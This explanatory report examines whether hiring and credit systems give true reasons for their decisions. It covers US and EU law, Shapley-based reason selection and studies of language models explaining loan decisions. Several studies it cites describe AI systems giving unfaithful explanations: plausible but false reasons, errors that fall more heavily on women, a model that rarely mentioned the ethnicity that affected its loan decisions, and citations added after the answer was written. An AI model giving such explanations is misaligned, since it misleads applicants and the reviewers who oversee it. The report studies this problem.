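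Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the lawsuit. A complete log could show whether they did. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This comparison is weak evidence either way, since the employers and jobs may differ and most applicants for any job get rejected. Rerunning the same applications with only the signs of age changed would be more informative.

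The case against Workday is about outcomes, so either side could win whether or not every reason the software gave was faithful.

**New York City's Local Law 144.** Employers that use certain automated hiring tools in the city must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates about the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity:

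impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 50% of women and 45% of men, the ratio for men is 0.90. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so an undisclosed 5-point preference might attract no attention. If the tool selected 10% of women and 5% of men, the same 5-point gap would give a ratio of 0.50. The audit tests outcomes and the notice provides disclosure, but neither checks the reason a tool gives for rejecting a particular person.

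Enforcement has been weak. The law carries penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California. They argue that its scores count as consumer reports, like credit reports, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, an employer would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors.

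The suit concerns disclosure and the accuracy of personal data. If Eightfold's report wrongly stated that Reyes had no SQL experience, she could have it corrected. But if the statement was accurate and her age was what lowered her score, being able to correct errors wouldn't help her.

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to requiring true reasons. It would have made employers and lenders give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much an AI system contributed. The legislature delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026. The new version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and requires a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it.

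Both versions mainly require disclosure, although a knowingly false description would presumably violate them. The European Union's right to an explanation, which also covers credit, similarly concerns the AI system's role in a decision. An employer that copied "no SQL experience" from its screening tool into a notice might believe it had given the real reason without testing whether SQL on Reyes's résumé would have changed the result.

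## Do credit denial notices state the real reasons?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and the reasons must match the factors the lender actually used. An unfaithful explanation can therefore break the law. The rules do not specify which factors count as the main ones, and different ways of choosing them can produce different notices for the same applicant. Lenders that use language models to write notices take a further risk, because a model can write a convincing letter that contradicts the calculation behind the refusal.

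### What a notice has to state

Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that maintains the regulation. Its official commentary on the section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also contains more specific rules:

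- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons can relate only to factors in that system, and the lender cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender has to give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
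- Mentioning that the lender used a credit report is not enough. If late payments in the report led to the refusal, the notice has to give them as the reason.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

These rules can be applied to Dana Reyes's first refusal, for which the lender gave the reason "insufficient income".

| What moved the decision | Is "insufficient income" an acceptable reason? |
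|---|---|
| Page 2, compared with the policy | Yes |
| The late payments | No. The notice has to name them, although the policy told staff to disregard them |
| The payslip, compared with a remembered minimum | Probably, because income was the deciding factor |
| Low income or late payments, either one being enough | Doubtful. Naming both would be safer |

In the third row, the notice is accurate even though the link to page 2 is wrong, because the lender has to disclose the factors behind the denial, not the documents. In the second row, an accurate notice would reveal that the lender broke its own policy, so the lender has a motive to give the false reason.

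The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If Reyes fails the scoring and a loan officer merely confirms the refusal, the officer should not substitute reasons of their own. If her score is borderline and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's review.

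### Two accepted methods, two different notices

Many lenders have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a denial from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average become the reasons.

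Suppose a lender with a pass mark of 80 refuses an applicant who scores 40:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment history | 15 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 16 | 17 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls short by 10 points on income, 20 on payment history and 11 on length of residence, so a notice with two reasons would name payment history and length of residence. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 25, 23 and 12, so the notice would name income and payment history. Both notices cite only factors the lender scored, and the commentary accepts either method.

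When a credit score is a sum of points, 10 points for income raise the total by 10, whatever the other factors are. In more complex models, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so a lender needs another way to divide the result among the factors.

### What the changes of 2025 and 2026 left in place

In 2022, the CFPB clarified in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of Regulation B's sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents.

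The CFPB withdrew both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) for reasons that applied to guidance in general. The agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back enforcement. The notice identifies no error in either circular and calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

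Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty, because neither had created it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official commentary were unaffected. A parallel version of Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also supports the 2023 circular's main warning about checklists. It states that a lender does not meet the requirement by ticking a listed reason that was not the factor it actually used.

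The CFPB then amended Regulation B but left the notice duty unchanged. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since July 21, 2026, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, adds conditions for lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test". Under that test, also called disparate impact, a policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm.

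The amended regulation still forbids disparate treatment, meaning treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. True reasons arguably matter more now that the effects test is gone, because a complaint under Regulation B depends more on what caused a particular refusal, and the notice is often the only explanation an applicant receives. Congress intended the duty to give reasons partly as a deterrent, believing that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and an unfaithful notice defeats that purpose. If a lender copied its notices from a model like Claude Sonnet 4, which rarely mentioned ethnicity when it affected loan decisions, it would hide that influence from applicants and perhaps from itself.

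The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, 2026, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such lawsuit. The notice duty does not depend on the outcome of the litigation.

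### How a lender gets from a model to a notice

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed a procedure for choosing reasons when the model is complex, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues examine it in detail. It has four steps:

1. The lender groups related inputs into factors that it can describe to an applicant. Several measures of past borrowing might form one factor called "credit history".
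2. It chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. It calculates how much each factor contributes to the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's, using Shapley values (the averaging method behind SHAP).
4. It names the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the model's estimated probability that the applicant will not repay. A probability of 20% gives a score of −1.39 and a probability of 50% gives 0, so a higher score means a higher estimated risk of default.

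The second step can change the reasons. Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a strong reference applicant, at the 75th percentile on every input, although they discuss others. A notice based on that kind of comparison might list Reyes's short time at her address because the reference applicant has lived in one place for 12 years. If most people who barely qualify have moved as recently as Reyes, that reason does little to explain why she was refused.

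Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. Their case is convincing because a notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approved them, and one purpose of the duty is to teach applicants where they fell short. The first method in the official commentary also uses people who barely passed as its reference. The procedure permits this choice, so a lender could adopt it without replacing its software.

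### When two problems matter only together

Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4 to the score, but only if they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

The lender calculates the Shapley value for the short history by averaging what it adds across the possible orders of the problems. The short history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before the high utilisation and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its value is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for utilisation.

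| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But the applicant would gain more by reducing utilisation, which would lower the score by 4 because the short history does no harm once utilisation is fixed. If the applicant needed a fall of 3.5 to qualify, paying down a credit card would be enough, but clearing the delinquency alone would not. If the utilisation figure was wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

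The argument for Shapley values is that they count each effect once. They add up to 9.5, the full difference between the applicant and the reference, while the figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. If "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, Shapley values are a sensible way to find them. But the commentary does not define the term this way, and a notice does not report each factor's share.

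Ranking factors by how much each would help if it alone improved can also miss real reasons. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as low income and late payments may have been in Reyes's first refusal, fixing only one doesn't help, so both score zero and might be left out of the notice. Shapley values would assign half of the penalty to each problem.

Even in the example with four problems, the individual effects would pick a poor pair:

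| The applicant fixes | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries, the largest Shapley values | 5.5 |
| Short history and high utilisation, the largest individual effects | 4 |
| High utilisation and delinquency | 7 |

Neither ranking finds the best pair, because each evaluates factors one at a time and then combines the top two. To make its notice as useful as possible, a lender would have to compare whole sets of reasons. It might also consider what people can realistically change, since a card balance can fall within weeks but a credit history takes years to lengthen.

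Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support using a reference point near the approval line but do not settle how to treat joint effects. They ask lenders that use the Shapley ranking to justify it. That seems right, because the reasons it produces here are all true, but the applicant would still miss the single change that would help most.

The first step, grouping, can also change which reasons appear, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the lender treats history and utilisation as a single factor called "credit history", that factor gets all 4 points and is listed first. If the lender instead splits delinquency into two equal factors, such as how many payments were late and how recently, each gets 1.5 points and neither appears on the notice. An auditor checking a lender's notices therefore needs to see how the lender grouped the inputs and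 whether it chose the groups before looking at individual refusals.

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the academics Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested tools for explaining credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They found that some tools could identify the inputs behind a model's refusals, but no tool was best in every respect. Shanklin and colleagues note that they used different criteria to judge the reasons than those tests did. A tool that is good at finding influential inputs could still produce the notice in the example, since delinquency and inquiries did influence the result.

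### Language models explaining another model's decision

A lender might give a language model a refused application and ask which factors led to the decision. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. They trained two models to predict default from 24 inputs: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between inputs. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, using the weights for the regression and SHAP for XGBoost.

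GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to name the four most important inputs. They received the borrower's details, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid, but not the ranking. The table shows the average share of their four choices that were in the reference top four, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
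|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would score about 17% on average, so without examples the language models were close to chance or below it. Scores as low as 6% suggest that they were applying general ideas about credit that didn't fit this regression, rather than guessing at random. They could hardly have done much better, since one borrower's details and a predicted risk don't show how the regression weighs its inputs. The language models described how lending usually works and presented this as the reasons for a particular decision.

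When Geng and colleagues gave language models the ranking and asked them to return it as an ordered list, the models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, writing delinquencies in the past "2 months" instead of "2 years". The researchers conclude that language models should put existing scores into words rather than replace the methods that calculate them.

However, writing a letter is harder than copying a list. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the applicant's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and whether each input had raised or lowered the risk. The models then wrote the applicant an explanation. One of the four datasets was German Credit, which contains 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s, and the researchers used 100 refusals from it. The table shows how often the models correctly stated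 whether an input had raised or lowered the risk.

| Language model | Correct direction on German Credit |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% |

The language models often gave inputs with large SHAP values as reasons for the refusal, even when those inputs had helped the applicant. This mistake accounted for 86% of the errors in direction across all four datasets. In German Credit, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described that input or two similar ones correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. A loan officer would probably not notice them without comparing the letter with the scores, because the false explanation makes more sense than the true one.

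The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini tended to present the checking account as the most important factor, whatever its rank. The checking account was actually the top factor for 57% of the men and 38% of the women, so the letters named the right top factor for 90% of men and 65% of women. The credit model did not use sex as an input, and the letters were judged against the same SHAP scores the language model had received. A lender with an acceptable credit model and carefully calculated scores could therefore still send women less accurate letters.

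Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps in accuracy between groups. With weaker models, ordinary code could catch many of these errors by comparing each reason in a letter with the sign of its score. A simpler option is to have code choose the reasons and use the language model only to word them.

### Does disagreement with SHAP prove a reason false?

These studies treat feature scores as the correct answer. This is reasonable for Van den Bulck and colleagues, because their language model's task was to report the scores it was given. When a language model makes the prediction itself, a mismatch between its stated reasons and SHAP scores is weaker evidence that the reasons are wrong.

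In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models estimate the chance that LendingClub borrowers would repay, based on 21 inputs. They asked each model whether an input generally helps, hurts or has no effect, then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans to see how the input had actually moved the model's estimates.

The paper's summary reports that the models' explanations "often fail" to match SHAP, but the detailed results show less disagreement. Of the two inputs the paper discusses closely, credit grade produced explanations that matched the SHAP values for all three models. For the ratio of debt to income, all three models' explanations said that a higher ratio hurts the applicant. This matched the SHAP values for two models, but in Gemma-2-9B the SHAP values showed high ratios helping. The models were also asked about inputs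 in general rather than a specific refusal, so their answers were closer to general statements about lending than to reasons for a decision.

The Gemma mismatch is not conclusive either, because the SHAP values behind it are only rough estimates. Calculating SHAP for a language model takes a lot of computation, so AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the 21 inputs per loan and took replacement values from five typical borrowers. Even that required about 440 calls to the model for each loan.

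Correlated inputs can also produce odd scores. The researchers trained a conventional model, LightGBM, on the same loans, and its SHAP values indicated that higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so the rate overlaps with the credit grade, and the model probably used one to offset the other. Attributing a refusal to the high interest rate would contradict the SHAP values, but might correctly describe the combined effect of the rate and grade.

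A reason can be true and useful even when it ranks low. In the example with four problems, if a language model's output gave high utilisation as the reason, it would not match either of the two largest Shapley values, yet improving utilisation would lower the score more than improving either factor in the official notice. A match would not prove that the output gave the real reason either, because a language model and a credit model may both reflect the same common sense about lending.

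The disagreement is a good reason to run a direct test. For Gemma-2-9B, a tester could raise the debt-to-income ratio on the same loans, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the predicted chance of repayment falls. This would check the model's explanation without having to choose a method for attributing the prediction to the 21 inputs.

### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

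An applicant who fixes a real cause named in a denial notice may still be denied the next time. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on explanations of this kind. The decisions came from rules for US public benefits and for access to computer systems, not from lenders.

In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home it could live in. Either fact alone made the family ineligible. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets were too high. The explanation was true and cited the correct regulation, but a family that followed it and reduced its assets would be denied again because of the home.

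The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. When several independent rules each forbid approval, a recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact behind each rule. In six of the seven rule systems, for at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons, citing a single correct reason was not enough. The study calculated these shares by listing every possible combination of facts, so they do not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

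For refusals with several reasons, the strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Adding an instruction to list every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had started below 90%.

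Language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help an applicant from those that wouldn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97. A reviewer who wants to know whether a notice will help an applicant should therefore ask that directly.

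Even the recourse-valid rates are optimistic, because they count an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval. For three small models, Arunkumar V extracted and applied the specific changes the explanations recommended. More than 80% of the explanations recommended a usable change, but the recommended changes led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

Credit scores usually differ from eligibility rules in that an improvement in one factor can make up for a weakness in another. But many lenders also have rules that automatically refuse an application, for example after a bankruptcy. The US commentary requires the lender to disclose the specific factor behind such a refusal. If a lender's software stops at the first rule an applicant fails, the notice will truthfully report that rule, but the applicant may learn about the next one only after applying again.

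US law does not guarantee approval to an applicant who fixes the stated problems, so a lender can send an accurate, lawful notice that doesn't tell the applicant enough to get approved. According to the commentary, long lists of reasons are unlikely to help either. As an honest compromise, a lender could name the main reasons and add that other problems would also have led to a refusal.

### What European law requires

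In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk.

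The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. One acceptable approach might be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

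The court's suggestion about different data matches a counterfactual test, and following it would involve more detail than a US notice, where a lender can write only "income". A European lender that followed the suggestion might tell Reyes that she would have been approved with an income of $3,000. That statement is easy to check, and it would be false if the late payments had caused the refusal. If either problem alone was enough for a refusal, no income would have changed the result, and a truthful explanation would have to mention both.

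This GDPR right generally covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply if a loan officer genuinely reviews each case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has no such limit and covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system, including credit scoring, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, and the Act's rules for high-risk credit systems are postponed until December 2027.

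Article 86 doesn't specify how to identify the main elements of a decision, and Regulation B doesn't define the principal reasons. The answer would depend on which reference applicant is chosen, how inputs are grouped and how joint effects are treated. The judgment gives lenders somewhat firmer guidance, because a statement about what would have changed the result can be tested on the model that made the decision.

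## Do people notice when the evidence shown is wrong?

Lenders and employers often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, including mistakes in its explanations. To do this, the person has to open the linked evidence, read it and be willing to disagree with the system. In experiments, people usually left links unopened, and reviewers largely followed racially biased recommendations. People checked more when the evidence was easy to reach, but even someone who checks all of it can't see whether the model used it.

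### Trust in citations that few people opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover the mouse over a number to see its web address. For some participants, the software swapped in addresses from other people's questions, so the citations were unrelated to the answer.

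Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write in their summary that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they report no separate test of the 0.13-point increase, which could easily be due to chance.

Noticing bad citations seems to explain little of the 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations. The two kinds looked the same until participants hovered over a citation, which they did in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For those checks to explain the gap, trust would have had to fall by about 2.7 points on the checked answers. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about half a point below answers with relevant citations. Some of the gap may reflect chance differences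 between the groups, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less. This is only a correlation, because Ding and colleagues randomly assigned the citations but let participants decide whether to check them. Checking could lower trust by exposing a bad source, but the researchers interpret the result as a sign that people were more likely to check answers they already doubted. Trust did not fall significantly on the questions that followed a check, even when the citation was random.

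### One bad link in an answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them on a 7-point scale for accuracy, trustworthiness and three similar qualities. One group of 785 saw the answers with links, and another of 814 saw the same answers without links.

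For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the group with links saw three of the altered versions, chosen at random. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Links or no links | +0.091 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
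| One bad link or none | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| One broken link or none | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| One irrelevant link or none | −0.009 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

Links increased trust only slightly, and a broken link took away at most about half of that increase. Irrelevant links are harder to spot than dead ones because they work but lead to the wrong page. Their effect is also much less certain, because the result is based on two answers and the range includes a loss larger than the whole increase. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid, but each altered answer had only one bad link, so the experiment can't show how people would react if every link were bad.

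### Which designs led to more checking

Even people whose task is to judge an answer may not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine chat systems and assess the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at about 22% and 12% respectively. The sample is too small to rank the systems reliably, but the low rates match those in the larger experiments.

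People checked the evidence far more often when they could open it in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, each shown with an AI verdict of true or false and two documents in expandable boxes. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or call for more research. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

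The table compares the design changes that increased checking.

| Design change | Effect on checking | Source | Randomised comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding links to an answer | 6 more seconds and 0.3 more clicks per page | Li and Aral | Yes |
| Five citations instead of one | 58% of people hovered at least once, up from 25% | Ding and colleagues | Yes |
| Documents in the same window instead of links | 64% opened everything, while 10–28% clicked links in earlier studies | Warren and colleagues | No |
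| No written explanation | 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who saw an explanation | Warren and colleagues | Yes |

The comparison between documents and links is the most striking but also the weakest, because the studies differed in much more than the display. In the fact-checking study, for example, people had little to do except judge the verdict. The increase with five citations may be partly accidental, because a mouse pointer is more likely to cross one of five numbers than a single number.

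The last row matters most for a screen like the one Dana Reyes's loan officer sees, which shows a written reason beside a link. A fluent explanation seems to satisfy some readers before they look at the evidence.

However, more checking did not clearly lead people to catch more errors. Participants who saw no explanation opened more documents but accepted wrong verdicts about as often as everyone else. Overall, participants accepted 73% of correct AI verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. The documents were the ones the system had based its verdicts on, so the study tested whether people could spot a wrong verdict, not whether they could spot evidence the system hadn't used.

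### Confidence labels and source labels

Chat systems can also display factuality indicators, signals meant to help readers judge whether an answer is true. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of them on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication, shown with a confidence label, a confidence percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

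The indicators made little difference. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but the differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants saw only screenshots with nothing to click, so the experiment can't show whether any indicator leads people to check more.

People in the study were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers were dangerous, such as a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times the correct one. Yet people who saw some signal of confidence rated correct answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were correct, so these uninformative labels affected the ratings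 about as much as actual correctness did.

In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. This is compatible with the low rates of checking in the experiments. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked fewer than 10% of the answers.

### Reviewing résumés with a biased assistant

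In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by the 528 who gave usable data. The decisions covered 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, two equally qualified candidates were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. All candidates were men, and their names and memberships signalled their race.

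Participants made their first decision without AI. They then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed its direction. The severe version recommended every qualified candidate of one race and none of the other. Since participants had to choose three people, nearly every selection favoured one group. The table gives the estimated chance that a selection favoured the White candidates.

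| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the tool was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted severe bias only a little. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the tool severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Reviewers may therefore follow a tool even when they sincerely report ignoring it.

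The study's design probably made it easy to go along with the AI. Participants had no stake in the result, and the qualified candidates were about equally good, so agreeing with the AI never meant choosing someone worse. But real hiring also often involves choosing between similar candidates. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, although hiring experience did not noticeably change how people responded. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether a written reason would have made the bias easier or harder to resist.

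### Judges, doctors and lenders

Professionals may do better than people recruited online, but two older studies are not encouraging. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The dermatology result is more relevant here because it suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice.

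*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes what could happen in lending when a model marks its own prediction as uncertain. A loan officer might accept a refusal marked uncertain without looking closer, so the warning changes nothing, like the ignored exception flags discussed earlier. The officer might also override an approval marked uncertain and refuse the applicant, which adds human bias to the process. These are hypothetical examples of how review could fail, so they don't measure how often it does.

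The loan-approval task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) is a suitable way to measure whether people notice when the evidence shown is wrong. Participants judge an application by themselves, then see the AI's advice and explanation and may change their decision. A lender could run the same task with its own loan officers and include explanations it knows to be unfaithful.

### What a careful reader still can't see

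A careful person could have found most of the faults in these experiments by noticing that a link didn't open or a page was irrelevant, or by checking a dose against a medical reference. Checking the cited page would not expose a post-rationalised citation, because the page exists and supports the claim.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even the relevant citations came from a web search that the software ran after the chatbot had written its answer, so the chatbot could not have used them. These citations earned the most trust. A participant who read every cited page would have found many of them convincing and had no way to discover that the chatbot had not used them.

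Some readers take a link as evidence of how the system worked. One interviewee in Warren and colleagues' October study said of a link, "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Better displays could strengthen this impression. If Reyes's loan officer could see page 2 beside the refusal, with the $2,900 highlighted, the officer would check the figure more often and find it correct every time, whether or not it had caused the refusal.

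### When support is enough

A reader checking a simple fact doesn't seem to need to know what the model used, as long as they open the cited page. If someone asks when the first iPhone came out and the linked page reliably gives 2007, the reader has good evidence for the date, wherever the model got it. This argument is less convincing for a disputed question, because a system that looks for sources after answering can cite pages that agree with its answer and leave out those that don't. Each citation would support its claim, but the reader would get a one-sided picture of the evidence.

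The reply is much weaker when the output is a judgement about a person. Reyes's screen shows two claims, that her take-home pay is $2,900 and that the lender refused her because of it. Page 2 supports the first claim. No page in her file could establish the second, which is about what the model did, so a reader who asks only for support will find none for the claim that matters most to Reyes.

Reyes's pay was below the minimum, but that may not justify the refusal, because the lender may be approving other people with the same pay. If the model enforces the minimum only for applicants with old late payments, it has refused Reyes for something the policy says to disregard. Every document her loan officer opens will still show that her income was too low.

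## How can a decision system be built and audited so that its explanations are accurate?

A loan officer who reads every document in a file still can't tell whether the system applies the minimum income to everyone. The lender has to prevent undisclosed influences when it builds the system, or test for them afterwards. Several designs tie the explanation to the decision more closely than asking a model for its reasons does. But each has a step where an undisclosed factor can still enter, so the lender also needs an audit.

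### Models that people can read directly

A scorecard needs no separate explanation, because the points it displays determine the result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She reasoned that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model would amount to the model itself. She also argued that on well-organised data, such as credit records, a readable model is often about as accurate as a complex one.

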